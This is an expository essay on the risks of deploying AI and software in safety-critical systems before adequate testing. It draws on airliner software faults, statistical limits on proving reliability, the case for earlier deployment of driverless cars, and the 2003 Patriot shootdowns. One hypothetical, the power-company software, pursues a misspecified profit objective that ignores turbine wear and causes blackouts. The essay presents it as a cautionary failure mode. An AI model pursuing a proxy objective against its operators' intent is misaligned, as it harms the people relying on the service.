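# Deploying AI in safety-critical systems before it is adequately tested, and what recall can repair

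## What testing before deployment and recall afterwards are for

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or seriously injure people, or cut off a service on which lives depend. Examples include aircraft flight controls, car brakes, missile defences and power grids. Makers and regulators can find a fault in such a system by testing it before it enters service, or they can repair, restrict or withdraw the system afterwards. Software has changed the balance between testing and later correction, because a new version can now reach thousands of machines within hours and can spread a new fault just as quickly. Artificial intelligence (AI) also makes testing harder.

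Two similar airliner faults came to light at different stages, one in testing before deployment and the other afterwards. On 8 December 2020 a Boeing 777-9, a large airliner then in flight test, pitched abruptly without any command from its pilots. It landed safely. Boeing investigated, prepared a software fix and told its test pilots how to avoid a repeat. But in May 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wrote to Boeing that the aircraft was "not yet ready" for certification flights, and asked it to complete every corrective action from its own investigation. *Citing a Serious Flight Test Incident and Lack of Design Maturity*, a Seattle Times report from June 2021 reprinted by AviationPros, reported that four test aircraft were flying and that Boeing had built at least 17 more for airlines, which it would have to park until the FAA certified the type.

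On 30 October 2025 an Airbus A320 on JetBlue flight 1230, from Cancun to Newark, dropped its nose in cruise. Eighteen passengers and four cabin crew suffered minor injuries, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, which draws on the US accident investigators' preliminary report. The French investigators, BEA, wrote in *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue* that the autopilot corrected the dive after four or five seconds, and that the dive probably began during a switchover between flight-control computers. Airbus (2025) concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data the flight controls depend on, and EASA, the European aviation regulator, traced the weakness to a software update.

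By then thousands of aircraft carried that update. On 28 November, 29 days after the event, EASA ordered airlines to replace version L104 of the elevator aileron computer with L103+ before an affected aircraft next carried passengers. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which later replaced the emergency order, explains that in the worst case an uncommanded elevator movement could overload the aircraft's structure. ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* put the number of affected aircraft at around 6,000. On newer aircraft the fix essentially reversed a recent update and took a few hours at most, while older ones needed new hardware.

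Neither fault involved AI, and they differ in some details. But the 777-9's fault mainly caused delays for Boeing, whereas the A320's injured 22 people and left airlines to rework a large part of the world's short-haul fleet in a weekend. The repair was quick because many aircraft could simply load an older, sound version of the software.

### Terms

The A320 order was in effect a recall, though aviation regulators do not use the word. EASA declared an unsafe condition, and operators had to fix every affected aircraft. It was not a grounding, which stops the whole fleet, as happened to the Boeing 787 in 2013 after batteries smouldered in flight. A320s without the faulty version kept flying, as ch-aviation noted.

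| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Developmental testing | Testing during design, usually by or with the developer, to find and fix faults | Boeing's 777-9 flights in 2020 |
| Operational testing | Testing with real users under realistic conditions, before or during fielding, preferably by someone independent of the developer | An ordinary squadron flies a new radar in a mock battle |
| Operating conditions | The places, weather, traffic, tasks and users for which a system has approval; for vehicles, the "operational design domain" | City streets in dry weather, for a driverless taxi |
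| Exposure | How much a system is in use, and so how often a rare fault can occur | Thousands of A320s in daily service, against four 777-9s in test |
| Regression | A fault that a new version introduces into something that worked before | The A320's weakness to radiation |
| Recall | A formal declaration that a fielded product has a safety defect, with a duty to remedy every unit; the product may stay in use | A carmaker declares a steering defect while owners go on driving |
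| Remedy | The repair, replacement or software change that a recall promises | A new steering rack, free of charge |
| Rollback | Returning a system to an earlier version | L104 back to L103+ |
| Over-the-air update | A software change that the maker sends to fielded units remotely | New braking software reaches parked cars by mobile network |
| Operating restriction | An order or decision that keeps a system in use but bars it from certain conditions | A company takes its driverless taxis off freeways |
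| Grounding | An order that takes a whole fleet out of service until someone fixes the fault | The Boeing 787 in 2013 |
| Staged rollout | Releasing a system or update to a small share of units, and widening only if nothing goes wrong | Twenty cars out of 2,000 run new software for a month |
| Fallback | What takes over when the system fails or someone switches it off: a human, an older system or a safe stop | A driver takes the wheel when lane-keeping cuts out |

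### When a deployment is premature

A deployment is premature when a system enters service before the evidence covers the conditions in which people will use it. In the simplest case, nobody has run the tests. In May 2021, Boeing had completed only one of three reviews that the FAA required of the 777-9's common core system, a set of shared computers that hosts about 56 of the aircraft's functions. If airlines had taken delivery then, the deployment would have been premature.

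Developers can also test a system under conditions that don't resemble its use. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a policy brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a hypothetical phone app that detects skin cancer with high accuracy in the developer's field tests. The test data come mainly from northern Europe, and when millions of Americans download the app, it misses cancers on dark skin.

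Sometimes tests reveal the danger and managers go ahead anyway. Before the space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets warned against flying in the cold. Arnold and Toner list the loss of Challenger among accidents that look predictable and preventable in retrospect. They also write that organisations cut testing short partly because a company or an army that waits may fall behind a rival that does not.

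Outcomes after deployment are a poor guide to whether a system was adequately tested, because a premature system can run for years without hurting anyone and a well-tested one can still fail. EASA's directive contains nothing about how Airbus tested L104, so the injuries near Tampa do not by themselves prove that Airbus released the update too early.

Whether a system has been adequately tested also depends on how much evidence is required. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that shifted risk thresholds for AI weaken long-established principles of safety engineering, under which many AI systems would count as unsafe. If that is right, an organisation can make a premature deployment look timely by lowering its standards, without further testing.

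### Why learned systems are harder to test

Programmers write conventional software as explicit instructions. A learned system instead gets its behaviour from training, which adjusts its internal numbers, or weights, until its outputs fit a large set of examples. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Department of the Air Force (DAF), starts from the view that the engineering principles behind aircraft testing apply equally to AI, then lists the differences that require new methods.

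The Air Force traditionally tested systems in two phases. Developmental testers checked a system against its technical specification. Operational testers then had representative crews use it in realistic conditions, and if it failed, it went back to development. The chapter *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) concludes that this routine served most weapon systems well for 70 years but fails for AI. Developers have to monitor a fielded model, retrain it as conditions change and test it again, so the two phases are no longer separate.

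One obstacle to testing is the lack of a full specification. A tester can measure landing gear against a stated load, but nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like, which is why engineers use machine learning for such tasks. *Evolution of Test and Evaluation in Future AI-Based DAF Systems* (2023) describes a persistent difficulty in knowing what requirements to test against, both for a model on its own and for a model inside a larger system. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that applied computer vision to drone video, had no formal requirements for model performance. A model was accepted mainly because the project team and the users agreed that it did well enough in operational conditions, compared with the existing methods. That is a reasonable way to pick a useful tool, but it is a weak safety argument because it leaves out conditions the users didn't encounter.

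The range of possible inputs is also far too large to cover. A greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 possible shades per pixel, can take 256 to the power of 10,000 forms, a number with more than 24,000 digits. Arnold and Toner contrast this with older automation, which engineers could often validate by exhaustive testing or mathematical analysis. They slightly overstate the difference, since most conventional programs also accept more inputs than anyone can try, but an engineer can read conventional code, see where its behaviour changes and test on either side of that point. A neural network has few such points that testers can identify, so they rely on samples. A sample can give confidence about average behaviour but very little about extreme cases, and testing for rare road accidents would take an enormous number of miles.

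Some inputs will differ in kind from anything in the training data. *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) gives the example of a model with no training data from below-freezing weather, which will not be accurate in the cold. Inputs may also change gradually, as dirt builds up on a sensor or a supplier updates the sensor's software. Models cannot reliably detect that an input lies outside their training data, so they may return a wrong answer without warning. This makes the Pentagon's nine-level scale of technology readiness a less reliable measure of maturity, because a successful demonstration in clear weather is poor evidence that a model will work in fog. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) points out that a model can reach level 7, a prototype at work in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike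 its training data.

Retraining puts earlier test results in doubt. The National Academies summary describes continuous learning that changes systems in the field, but according to the chapter on requirements, most current models do not learn by themselves once in use. Their behaviour changes when somebody retrains or updates them. Performance can then shift a good deal, and corrupt new data can make a model worse. Reviewers of conventional software can compare two versions line by line and concentrate on the changes, but retraining can alter every weight in a model at once. Testers therefore have to repeat the old tests along with the new ones, which is called regression testing.

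The National Academies committee agreed with the Pentagon's operational test office that every substantive update to a safety-critical military system needs an operational test before fielding, in simulation if necessary. The committee also expected that later versions would usually need shorter tests. Shorter tests are safe only when testers can tell how much of the system's behavior a change affects, which they often can't do after a neural network is retrained.

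The people who work with the system change too. Arnold and Toner describe operators who come to trust a machine that nearly always works, stop watching it closely and hesitate to step in when it behaves oddly. Browne and Bailey describe the opposite error, in which operators reject sound advice. A safety driver is probably a better fallback in the first week of a trial than after six uneventful months, and a short trial would miss any decline.

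### Robustness, specification and assurance

Arnold and Toner sort AI failures into three kinds. They invented their examples, mostly basing them on real incidents, so the examples show how such failures happen but not how often.

In a failure of robustness, an abnormal or unexpected input makes the system malfunction. In an example from the brief, a driverless-taxi company trains its cars to brake for human faces. Engineers step in front of speeding cars on the test range, the cars stop, and the company sends the update to its whole fleet. But city buses are carrying posters for a Bruce Springsteen tour. The cars mistake the printed face for a pedestrian and stop short, causing thousands of collisions. The company had confirmed that the cars would brake for a person but had not tested what else would make them brake. A staged rollout in one city might have exposed the fault after a few minor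 collisions. Sharing one model across a fleet is a further hazard because all the cars can make the same mistake, whereas a thousand human drivers would not all misread the same poster.

A failure of specification occurs when a system pursues something subtly different from what its designer or operator intended. Arnold and Toner give the example of a power company whose software runs generating plants for profit, with an objective that leaves out wear on the turbines. In the fifth week of a heat wave, dozens of turbines fail and blackouts follow. Tests against the stated objective would have missed the flaw, because the software was meeting that objective. The software was already in its second version, which the company had repaired after bad input data caused an earlier blackout. A remedy aimed at one accident can easily leave a flawed objective in place, as this repair did.

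Assurance fails when people cannot adequately monitor or control a system in operation. In the brief, the software that directs New York's ambulances starts sending them from all over the city to a few hospitals in Queens on 1 January. The dispatchers notice but let it run, because its odd decisions had always turned out well, and patients die in traffic. Recall cannot protect patients during those hours, because it can begin only after somebody has recognised a failure and acted on it.

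### Approval before sale, and self-certification with recall

Industries divide the work between testing and recall differently. An airliner's maker must prove its case to a regulator before delivering the aircraft, so the 777-9 stayed out of service while the FAA asked for more data. A US carmaker certifies its own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards and may sell them without government approval of the design. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can investigate afterwards and seek a recall, but by then the vehicles are on the road and the regulator has to show that a defect exists. Approval before sale is slow. In June 2021 the Seattle Times expected almost four years between the 777X's first flight and its certification, compared with just over 13 months for the Boeing 737 MAX. Approval also doesn't guarantee safety, as two 737 MAXs crashed after the model was approved.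 This may be partly because the FAA relies on engineers inside Boeing to do checks on its behalf. Self-certification gets useful products to buyers sooner but leaves more faults to be discovered in use. Over-the-air updates strengthen that tendency, because a maker that can repair every car overnight has less to lose by finding a fault late.

### Evidence from older automation

Much of the best evidence on premature deployment comes from systems whose faults did not involve machine learning. The Patriot missile batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, the flight controls of the 737 MAX and the CrowdStrike security update of July 2024 all failed because of conventional software and the way people used it. Investigators have examined these failures more thoroughly than most accidents involving learned systems so far. Arnold and Toner also use the 737 MAX as an example of haste under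 competition, and note that it does not use machine learning. These cases are useful for understanding hurried tests, misplaced trust and fallbacks that do not work, because such problems do not depend on whether the software's behaviour was programmed or learned. They are less useful for understanding repair. Engineers could find and rewrite the faulty logic in the 737 MAX, but with a learned model they may be able to do little more than retrain it or restrict what it can do, and then test again.

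## How much testing shows that a system is safe

A test without failures puts an upper limit on a system's failure rate, and a longer test lowers that limit. Calculating the limit works equally well for learned and conventional software, because it involves counting failures without considering how the system works. The calculation also shows how far test driving and test flying fall short of demonstrating the safety that people expect of cars and airliners.

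### The bound from a test without failures

Suppose a car fails at an average rate of r per mile, and each mile carries the same small risk whatever happened on the miles before it. The chance of driving n miles with no failure is then e^(−rn), where e is about 2.718. When rn equals 3, that chance is just under 5%. So if the car completes n miles without failing, testers can rule out any failure rate above about 3/n with 95% confidence. For example, they can claim at most one failure per 1,000 miles after 3,000 miles without a failure, and at most one per million after 3 million.

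The 95% means that if the true rate were above the limit, fewer than five in every hundred tests of that length would come out clean. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the car is safe, because that chance also depends on how likely it was, before any testing, that the car was safe.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied this calculation to road deaths. In 2013 the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles of driving. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a developer would have to drive them for 275 million miles without a single death. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, would need about 12.5 years. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, pointed out that 10,000 cars could cover the distance in six weeks, but a company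 with 10,000 cars on public roads has in effect already deployed them. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015, less than half of one percent of the total. (That project became Waymo, whose driverless taxis have since driven far more.)

A single death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. A lower confidence level would reduce it. Carmakers sometimes accept 50% confidence when they test components, and at that level 64 million miles without a death would be enough. The same hundred cars could drive that distance in about three years.

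It takes far more driving to show that driverless cars are safer than human drivers. If their true death rate were 20% lower, they would have to drive about 5 billion miles for an even chance of showing it, and 11 billion miles for an 80% chance. The hundred cars would need roughly 500 years for the longer test. Over 11 billion miles, human drivers would be involved in about 124 deaths and the safer cars in about 99. With fewer miles, luck could too easily explain the gap. Halving the improvement more than quadruples the distance, and Kalra and Paddock calculated that a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles to show.

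Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so testing their rates takes less driving. The table gives Kalra and Paddock's results at 95% confidence. The last row also assumes an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement.

| What the developer wants to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
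| Rate no higher than that of human drivers, from a test without failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
| Rate 20% lower than that of human drivers | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

Even these distances are optimistic, because the calculation assumes that the rate for human drivers is fixed and exactly known. US road deaths per mile fell by more than a third between 1994 and 2013, and many minor crashes go unreported.

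Peter Bishop, an engineer at the safety consultancy Adelard, replied that testers could count crashes instead of deaths. In a message to a system-safety mailing list, *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (Bishop, 2016), he reasoned that seat belts and airbags will still keep many crashes from being fatal, whoever is driving. He estimated that a hundred cars each driving 10,000 miles in a year would then provide enough evidence. Counting crashes is a sensible way to get early evidence, but it assumes that a driverless car's crashes are about as deadly as a person's. A car that rarely has minor crashes but occasionally fails to detect a stopped lorry on a freeway could crash less often than human drivers and still kill more people. The estimate also assumes that the cars don't crash during the test, but Google's cars had 11 crashes in their 1.3 million miles, most of them too minor to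 report to the authorities.

### Aviation's target of one failure per billion hours

Civil aviation standards are much stricter. For some safety-critical equipment on airliners, the chance of catastrophic failure must be below one in a billion per flight hour. To show this by the 3/n rule, testers would need 3 billion hours without a failure. If each of the roughly 6,000 Airbus A320s that had to change software in November 2025 flew 3,000 hours a year, together they would take about 167 years to reach that total.

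In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli worked through a still stricter requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails on average once in 10 billion hours. With ten copies running side by side, testers would wait 114,155 years on average to see one failure, and one failure is too few for a good estimate. With 10,000 copies, the wait would still be 114 years.

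They then asked whether engineers could shorten the testing by plotting how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix faults, and extending the line. Engineers call this a reliability growth model. It would not save much time, even if the trend were perfectly reliable. In one set of experimental data, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. On that trend, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target, and the later bugs would be so rare that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

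Running tests faster than real time can help with systems that receive inputs infrequently. If software received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, about 16 days of testing would cover enough operating time. Flight controls receive at least ten inputs a second, so covering the same operating time at that testing speed would take more than a million years. Testers also have to check whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it.

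An aircraft can carry several computers so that one takes over when another breaks. The most promising idea for software was to copy this by having three programs, written by separate teams, vote on each output. If each program failed once in a million runs, and the failures were independent, two would fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. Experiments also cannot show that joint failures are rare enough in a highly reliable system. If they happened once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would most likely reveal none.

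Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion after also considering other evidence, such as developers' use of good engineering practice. Combining different kinds of evidence supported stronger claims about reliability, but these often still fell several orders of magnitude short of what was required. Littlewood and Strigini objected to certification that sets a reliability requirement no one can prove has been met and then accepts evidence too weak to support it. They did not conclude that society should ban such software. A regulator could refuse approval, or approve the system while admitting limited confidence. It could also set a looser requirement for the system's early life and openly treat the decision as a political one about acceptable risk.

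Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited the argument two decades later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and thought it still held. They also corrected a common misreading by other engineers, who had cited them as saying that nobody can support a claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. They had set no such limit, and thought it absurd to apply the same limit to everything from a nuclear shutdown system with a few lines of code to air traffic control.

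Some engineers object to putting probabilities on design faults. They think it wastes effort and tempts people to fool themselves, and they would rather improve engineering practices. Littlewood and Strigini answer that a dispute over which practices are better is a dispute about how often the resulting systems will have accidents, so it cannot avoid probabilities. That seems right, although the probabilities are still hard to obtain. A system can also meet a safety target without anyone having proved that it does. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) observes that scheduled air travel has been remarkably safe despite these difficulties.

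### How many events happen before a repair

Developers can't test long enough to find every rare fault, so some faults will still be present when the system enters service. The harm they do depends on how much people use the system and how quickly someone fixes them. The example below uses invented numbers.

A fault in a driverless car's software causes a dangerous event once per million miles on average. The developer tests the car for 300,000 miles before release, so rn is 0.3 and the chance of seeing nothing is e^(−0.3), or 74%. The most likely result of the test is that the fault goes into service unnoticed. The fleet then drives 2 million miles a week. If detection and repair take eight weeks, the cars drive 16 million miles with the fault and have about 16 events. In general:

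*events before correction = rate × exposure per week × weeks to detect, decide and repair*

Testing reduces the rate of failures per unit of exposure, because faults found before release don't reach the public and those that remain tend to be rarer. Exposure can be measured in miles, flight hours, or the number of sorties that aircraft fly within range of a missile battery. Recall reduces the number of weeks that a faulty system stays in use. An operating restriction, such as keeping self-driving cars off freeways, reduces exposure even before engineers have a remedy.

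In the next table, one number changes at a time. The last column is the chance that the test misses the fault, multiplied by the number of events that follow if it does.

| Illustration | Chance that the test misses the fault | Events if it does | Average events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 test miles, full fleet, eight weeks | 74% | 16 | 11.9 |
| Ten times as much testing | 5% | 16 | 0.8 |
| Correction in one week | 74% | 2 | 1.5 |
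| One-tenth of the fleet for the eight weeks | 74% | 1.6 | 1.2 |

For a fault of this frequency, more testing and faster repair are reasonable substitutes for each other. But a fault that occurs once per 100 million miles would go undetected in the 3-million-mile test 97% of the time, so the developer depends on finding and repairing very rare faults after release.

The formula does not fully show one weakness of recall, which is that the time needed to detect a fault depends on how often the fault occurs. If engineers need three events to recognise a pattern, the fleet will have three events whatever its size. A larger fleet has them sooner, and then has more while the company decides what to do. That decision can take much longer than the repair, as it did with the A320. Where one event can kill hundreds of people, waiting for even the first is unacceptable, which is a good reason to demand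 proof of safety before an airliner enters service.

### When the sums stop working

The formulas apply only if the software stays the same. Suppose the fleet above gets a new version every four weeks. Each version then drives 8 million miles, and if none of those miles brings a death, the developer can claim only that the rate is at most 37.5 deaths per 100 million miles, about 34 times the human rate. To claim a lower limit, the developer has to count miles that earlier versions drove and argue that the new version is no worse. That is much harder to argue for a retrained neural network than for a few changed lines of conventional code. Pooling the miles of all versions without such an argument would hide the kind of regression that the A320 update introduced.

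The formulas also treat each mile as a separate trial, but cars that share software can all fail from one cause. Suppose a fault appears only during a kind of flood that hits a city about once every two years. A six-month test has a 78% chance of missing it, and adding a thousand cars makes no difference, because the fault can't appear unless a flood occurs. When the flood comes, hundreds of cars may fail in one afternoon. The long-run average could still be one event per million miles, but the eight weeks in the example would matter little, since all the harm would happen before anyone could order a recall.

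Finally, test conditions have to match the conditions of use. Suppose that the fault in the example occurs only in heavy rain, once per 20,000 rainy miles, and that 2% of the fleet's driving is in heavy rain. The overall rate is then one event per million miles. If the developer drives the 300,000 test miles only in a dry city, the test will always miss the fault, compared with 74% of the time if the test miles matched the fleet's driving. Test cars have also usually carried trained drivers who take over when something looks wrong. Engineers then work out what the car would have done if left alone, so the failure count depends partly on their judgement.

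### What other evidence can add

In the rain example, if testers drive half of the 300,000 miles in heavy rain, the chance of missing the fault falls from 74% to less than 0.1%. Scenario tests use the same approach. Testers pick dangerous situations, such as a child running out from behind a parked van, and repeat them far more often than they would occur in ordinary driving. This makes testers much more likely to find faults that appear in those situations, but it doesn't help with situations nobody thought of. To turn the results into an accident rate, testers also have to know how often each situation occurs on real roads.

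Simulation makes very long tests practical. A developer can run thousands of virtual cars at once and repeat the whole test for each new version, which partly solves the problem of updates. Littlewood and Strigini accepted in 2011 that fast computers had made far longer tests possible, but warned that testers then have to trust the harness, which feeds inputs to the software, and the oracle, which judges whether each output is correct. If there is a 1% chance that the simulator leaves out some deadly hazard, a billion more simulated miles won't reduce that 1%. Kalra and Paddock recommended simulation, scenario tests and pilot studies as supplements to road testing, but thought some uncertainty would remain even with all of them.

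A safety case organises such evidence into an argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer breaks the overall claim into smaller ones, supports each with tests or analysis, and states the assumptions. A reviewer can then see that a claim about braking rests, for example, on a simulator whose accuracy in snow nobody has checked. However, a well-organised argument can still rest on a false assumption. Developers often cite compliance with a standard as evidence, but compliance proves less than it seems to. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics and software, recommends statistical testing but acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability that way. Littlewood and Strigini found it astonishing that the standard's users had not agreed what reliability they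 could claim after following it.

Strigini uses a simple calculation to show how much such doubts matter. Suppose that 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident on at most one flight in 10 million, but that the safety analysis was wrong for the other 10%, which have an accident on one flight in 100. A passenger who boards a new model without knowing which kind it is has about a one in 1,000 chance of an accident. The figures are deliberately extreme, but they show that the chance of a mistake in the analysis can matter more than the calculated risk. Strigini proposes a backup claim, a weaker limit on the accident rate that would hold even if the main analysis was wrong. If separate evidence showed that no certified model could have an accident more than once in 10,000 flights, the passenger's risk would fall to about one in 100,000.

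Accident-free service is also evidence of safety. In Strigini's example, a tenth of aircraft models are bad and crash once in a hundred flights. A bad model would almost certainly crash within its first 1,000 flights, so a passenger on a model that has completed 1,000 safe flights faces a risk of only about one in 7 million. A staged rollout uses this evidence, but its early stages reveal only faults that cause frequent accidents. If the bad models crashed once in 100,000 flights, the airline would learn almost nothing from 1,000 safe flights about which kind it had.

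If 1% of the driverless fleet runs a new version for four weeks, those cars drive 80,000 miles. That would almost certainly be enough to reveal a fault that occurs once every 10,000 miles, but there is a 92% chance that it would miss one that occurs once every million miles. A developer therefore has to widen the release in steps and monitor each one closely. This approach also relies on the first cars meeting the same conditions as the later ones, and on somebody recognising a warning sign and having the authority to stop the release.

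### The case for deploying earlier

Waiting for more evidence also leads to deaths if the system in use today is dangerous. More than 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016. In *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves (2017) compared allowing automated cars on sale once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. The earlier introduction saved more lives in the short term under nearly all the conditions they tried, and in the long term under all of them (quoted in Canadian Underwriter, *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives*).

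RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 scenarios RAND examined. In one, self-driving cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020, improve to about 90% safer by 2035, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, the cars don't go on sale until 2040, when they are already nearly perfect, and they save 580,000 lives by 2070. The difference of 520,000 lives comes mostly from the extra years of having safer cars on the road.

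These are projections from chosen assumptions, not forecasts. RAND explains that users of its model choose how quickly drivers adopt the cars and how quickly the cars improve. In the two futures above, the cars become nearly perfect five years sooner if the public is already using them, because developers learn from the extra miles. That is plausible for a learned system, but it depends on companies collecting the right data and on new versions not introducing new faults. Kalra and Groves also cautioned that a bad crash could turn the public against the whole technology, and Kalra thought the right moment to introduce the cars probably lay somewhere between "just better than average" and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, a company developing driverless vehicles, and said that he had no influence on the research.

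The hardest assumption to satisfy is that the cars are 10% safer than human drivers when they go on sale. Kalra and Groves acknowledged that there was no accepted way to tell whether they are. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, a developer would need to drive about 51 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing a 10% improvement in the death rate. A policy of selling cars as soon as they are slightly safer than human drivers therefore can't rely on test driving to show when that happens.

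But wide use would supply the evidence quickly. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, so 51 billion miles is less than 2% of one year's traffic. Human drivers would be involved in about 560 deaths over that distance. If the new cars turned out to be 10% worse, about 56 more people would die before we found out, which is very few compared with half a million. This is a serious argument for a monitored early release, but it holds only if somebody counts the deaths honestly and can take the cars off the road if the count is bad. The cars must also be only slightly worse than human drivers, with no shared fault that could affect a whole fleet at once.

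The argument is weaker where the existing system already works well. The A320's older software was sound enough for the European regulator to order airlines to return to it, so testing its replacement for a few more months would probably have done passengers very little harm.

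## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that fires missiles at hostile aircraft and incoming missiles. The Army had used it for 19 years when the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003. In the first two weeks of the war, Patriot missiles destroyed two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, and killed the three men aboard them. Patriot's computer classified targets using rules that engineers had programmed, unlike the machine-learning AI the Pentagon has adopted more recently. Testers had found some of the faults before the accidents. Commanders could not simply take the system out of service, because Iraq was firing ballistic missiles.

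### How Patriot classified a target

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station for its operators. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. The radar follows each object in the sky as a "track", and the computer compares the track's flight path with stored criteria for aircraft, ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmissions. The battery also uses identification friend or foe (IFF), in which it sends out a coded radio signal and equipment on friendly aircraft replies automatically. Coalition aircraft in Iraq used an unencrypted form, Mode 1, and an encrypted one, Mode 4. The computer counted the lack of a reply as one sign of a hostile missile.

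Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorises it, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), he traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. He thought the mode suited Safeguard but not Patriot, which operates lower down, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are more likely. When the Army first fielded Patriot, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, when crews had to engage Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrived too fast for people to control each step.

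### The Tornado

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF Board of Inquiry. At 2:48 am local time, the Tornado was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait and had just begun its descent from about 18,000 feet. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles. The Tornado's descent matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the symbol for one appeared on the crew's screen, heading directly towards them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

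Several safeguards had failed by then. The criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Board thought they should have been limited to the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's Mode 4 equipment had passed a check on the ground, but the Board found no firm evidence that it answered any signal during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. The airmen could follow the procedure for aircraft without working IFF only if they knew theirs had failed. The battery also had no Mode 1 codes loaded. The Board counted this as a contributory factor, although a power failure might have stopped Mode 1 replies as well.

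The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio, through a neighbouring battery. They lacked the wider picture of air traffic that might have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft with broken IFF. The people who planned the Tornado's route home had not accounted for the Patriot batteries' positions.

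The crew were supposed to catch the computer's mistakes, but nearly everything they knew about the track came from that computer. The Board believed that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the track had been a real missile, and the Army had trained them to engage early. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence by the crew.

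### The F/A-18

PBS NewsHour's *British Fighter Downed by American Patriot Missile* (2003) reported that a British military spokesman promised "rapid steps" to prevent a repetition. Two days after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy's and fired a missile at it, but no one was hurt. Ding (2024) writes in *Machine Failing*, a study of software in military accidents, that pilots had come to fear flying near Patriots because the radars locked on to them so often. Lieutenant Nathan White, a Navy pilot, named Patriots as one of his top concerns in his last e-mail home, according to UPI (2003).

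After the Tornado's loss, commanders ordered Patriot units to put their launchers on standby. The computers could keep classifying tracks in automatic mode, but no battery could fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready". Hawley believes commanders wanted a second look at each target before the system engaged it.

On 2 April White was flying back towards his carrier when Patriot falsely detected a ballistic missile near Karbala. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. Ding writes that when nearby Patriot radars followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create a "ghost track" that looked like a missile's path. A working IFF set, which would have protected the Tornado's crew, probably could not have protected White, because the computer was plotting an object that wasn't there.

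The officer directing the engagement at battalion headquarters then gave the order, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant for the batteries to prepare, but they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. Hawley thinks the officer either did not know this would happen or forgot under pressure. The missile was a PAC-3, the newest type, which uses its own seeker to steer into the target in the last part of its flight. There was no ballistic missile there, so the seeker locked on to White's aircraft.

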